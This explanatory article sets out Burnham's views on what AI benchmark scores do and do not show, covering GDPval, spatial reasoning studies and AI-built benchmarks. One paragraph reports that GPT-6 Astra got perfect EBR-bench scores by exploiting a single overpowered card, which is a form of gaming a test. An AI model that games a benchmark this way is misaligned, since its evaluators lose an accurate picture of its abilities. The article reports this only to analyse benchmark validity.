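Burnham holds that a high benchmark score shows a model can do tasks like the ones in the benchmark, and that any broader conclusion needs separate evidence. He applied this rule to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional office tasks, in which the model receives the documents it needs and usually returns a single document.

Adamczewski said OpenAI had presented GDPval as something like a leading indicator of automation, but productivity statistics had not risen with its scores. Burnham thought the catchy name had encouraged people to expect too much. The tasks leave out most of what surrounds them in a real job, so a high score means a worker can hand a self-contained report to AI, but it is little evidence of whether the employer still needs the worker. He credited his colleague Florian Brand with a comparison to programming, where AI that fixes bugs and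 adds small features has changed how engineers spend their day without replacing them. Brand and Burnham had reached the same conclusion in a February Epoch AI report on benchmarks said to measure economic value.

A later result on EBR-bench, the board-game benchmark that Burnham and his Epoch AI colleague Benjamin Ou had reported on in July, illustrates the rule. According to Ou, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by October. The model had found one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. The score was evidence of ingenuity with that card, but not of the gradual learning the benchmark was meant to measure.

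Adamczewski accepted the rule but thought it missed a pattern. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of the expert science questions in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than followed. Many people had made similar mistakes with one benchmark after another. He suspected that tests cannot easily capture the complexity of long, real-world work, and that this "benchmark-reality gap" would persist even as tests became more realistic.

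Burnham replied that people had always expected too much from benchmarks, and that benchmarks had improved since the critique he wrote before joining Epoch. He added that AI had already had large effects, since investors had committed huge sums and consumers were paying for the products. His example was the Winograd schema, a sentence in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. He said AI's mastery of these was a sign that people would soon be able to talk to computers, even though the world did not change overnight. Adamczewski doubted that AI would have had much impact if it had never improved beyond that level.

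Adamczewski has the stronger case on this point. Burnham's rule prevents false conclusions mainly by allowing fewer conclusions of any kind, and most people who look at a benchmark want to know about work it does not include. Investment is also weak evidence of real-world effects, because investors may have relied on the same benchmark scores. Revenue is better evidence, though it shows what customers will pay for rather than how much more they produce.

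Burnham's proposals partly addressed the gap. He wanted longer tasks, which he also called for in his May essay, along with realistic settings and human judges where possible. He suggested using people who already judge human work. At the 2025 mathematics olympiad, the official graders had marked Google's anonymous solutions by the same process as the students'. Similarly, an AI could enter a short-story contest or submit a paper for peer review. He accepted that results would arrive more slowly.

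### Spatial reasoning

In January 2026, Burnham and Ho interviewed Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, on an Epoch AI podcast. Litt judged the best AI to be at about the level of easy or medium olympiad problems. He doubted that it had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, because finding a lemma in the literature is rarely what slows research. But he expected AI to settle some mildly interesting conjectures within a year, and it has since done considerably more.

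Burnham guessed, based on his essays on contest problems, that models were weak at spatial reasoning and did best when they could solve a problem by manipulating symbols. Litt was sceptical. He said that mathematicians think in very different ways and that some well-known geometers cannot form mental images at all. He added that there were only three or four strong models to study, so their strengths and weaknesses might be accidents. He thought the main obstacle was that no model could do a task that takes a person six months.

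He also thought models were poor at algebraic geometry, his own field. That weakness did not last, at least for questions with definite answers. By the end of September, models had solved all but one of the 100 Leipzig questions, 36 of which involved algebraic geometry.

Burnham returned to spatial reasoning with Aiden Ament, a researcher on his team. They tested whether models could spot assembly mistakes in 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to Ament's Epoch AI staff page, which lists the study under 23 September 2026. Open-weight models were about seven months behind the others. Sixty photos are enough to establish a rise of that size, but not to reliably separate two models a few points apart, and three pieces of furniture are a narrow sample of physical work. The result suggests that the weakness Burnham suspected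 was real and that developers have since reduced it. The study did not test whether this weakness ever explained the models' laborious approach to geometry problems.

### Benchmarks made by AI

In May, Ho asked Burnham how AI would change the way benchmarks are built. Burnham said the remaining difficulty was taste. Models could write the code, but he had not been impressed by the unsolved problems they suggested for his collection. He guessed that someone would be able to ask an AI for a benchmark in a given field and get one in six months to three years, and he leaned towards the later end.

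The earliest date in that range, November 2026, has only just passed. For September's Erdős benchmark, Bloom chose all 68 problems, and AI wrote the formal statements of 18 under Epoch's direction. Google's collection already had the other 50 in Lean. October results from InnovationEval, another new Epoch benchmark, showed that leading models could not yet automate AI research and development (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The forecast will be hard to settle because Burnham did not say how good the benchmark would have to be. A current model will produce some kind of test if asked, but finding tasks that experts consider worth solving is harder.

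The podcast page of 1 May 2026 is the latest dated confirmation that Burnham leads the team. He was still publishing benchmark studies with Epoch colleagues in late September. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* in November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) referred to Alexander Barry as head of capabilities tracking and reported no change in Burnham's role.
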